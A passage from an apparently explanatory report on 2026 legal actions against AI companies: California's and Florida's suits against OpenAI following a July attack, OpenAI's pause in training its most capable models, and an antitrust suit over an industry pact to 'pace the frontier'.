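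State governments may have an easier time in court than the nonprofits, because a state does not have to prove that it lost money. It can also seek penalties as well as an injunction. Four days after the groups sued, California sued OpenAI over the July attack under the same law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards.

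Florida had already gone further. In September its attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without an outside party's approval (Walker and Lotz 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models the previous week (Downing 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). The request therefore cannot have caused the pause, though Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, under way since June, and the aftermath of the July attack may have contributed.

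Another lawsuit against many of the same companies could work against safety advocates. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", or slow AI development together. If the users win, a company that wanted to slow down would have to do so alone and risk losing customers to the others. That risk would give safety advocates a reason to side with the AI companies in this case.
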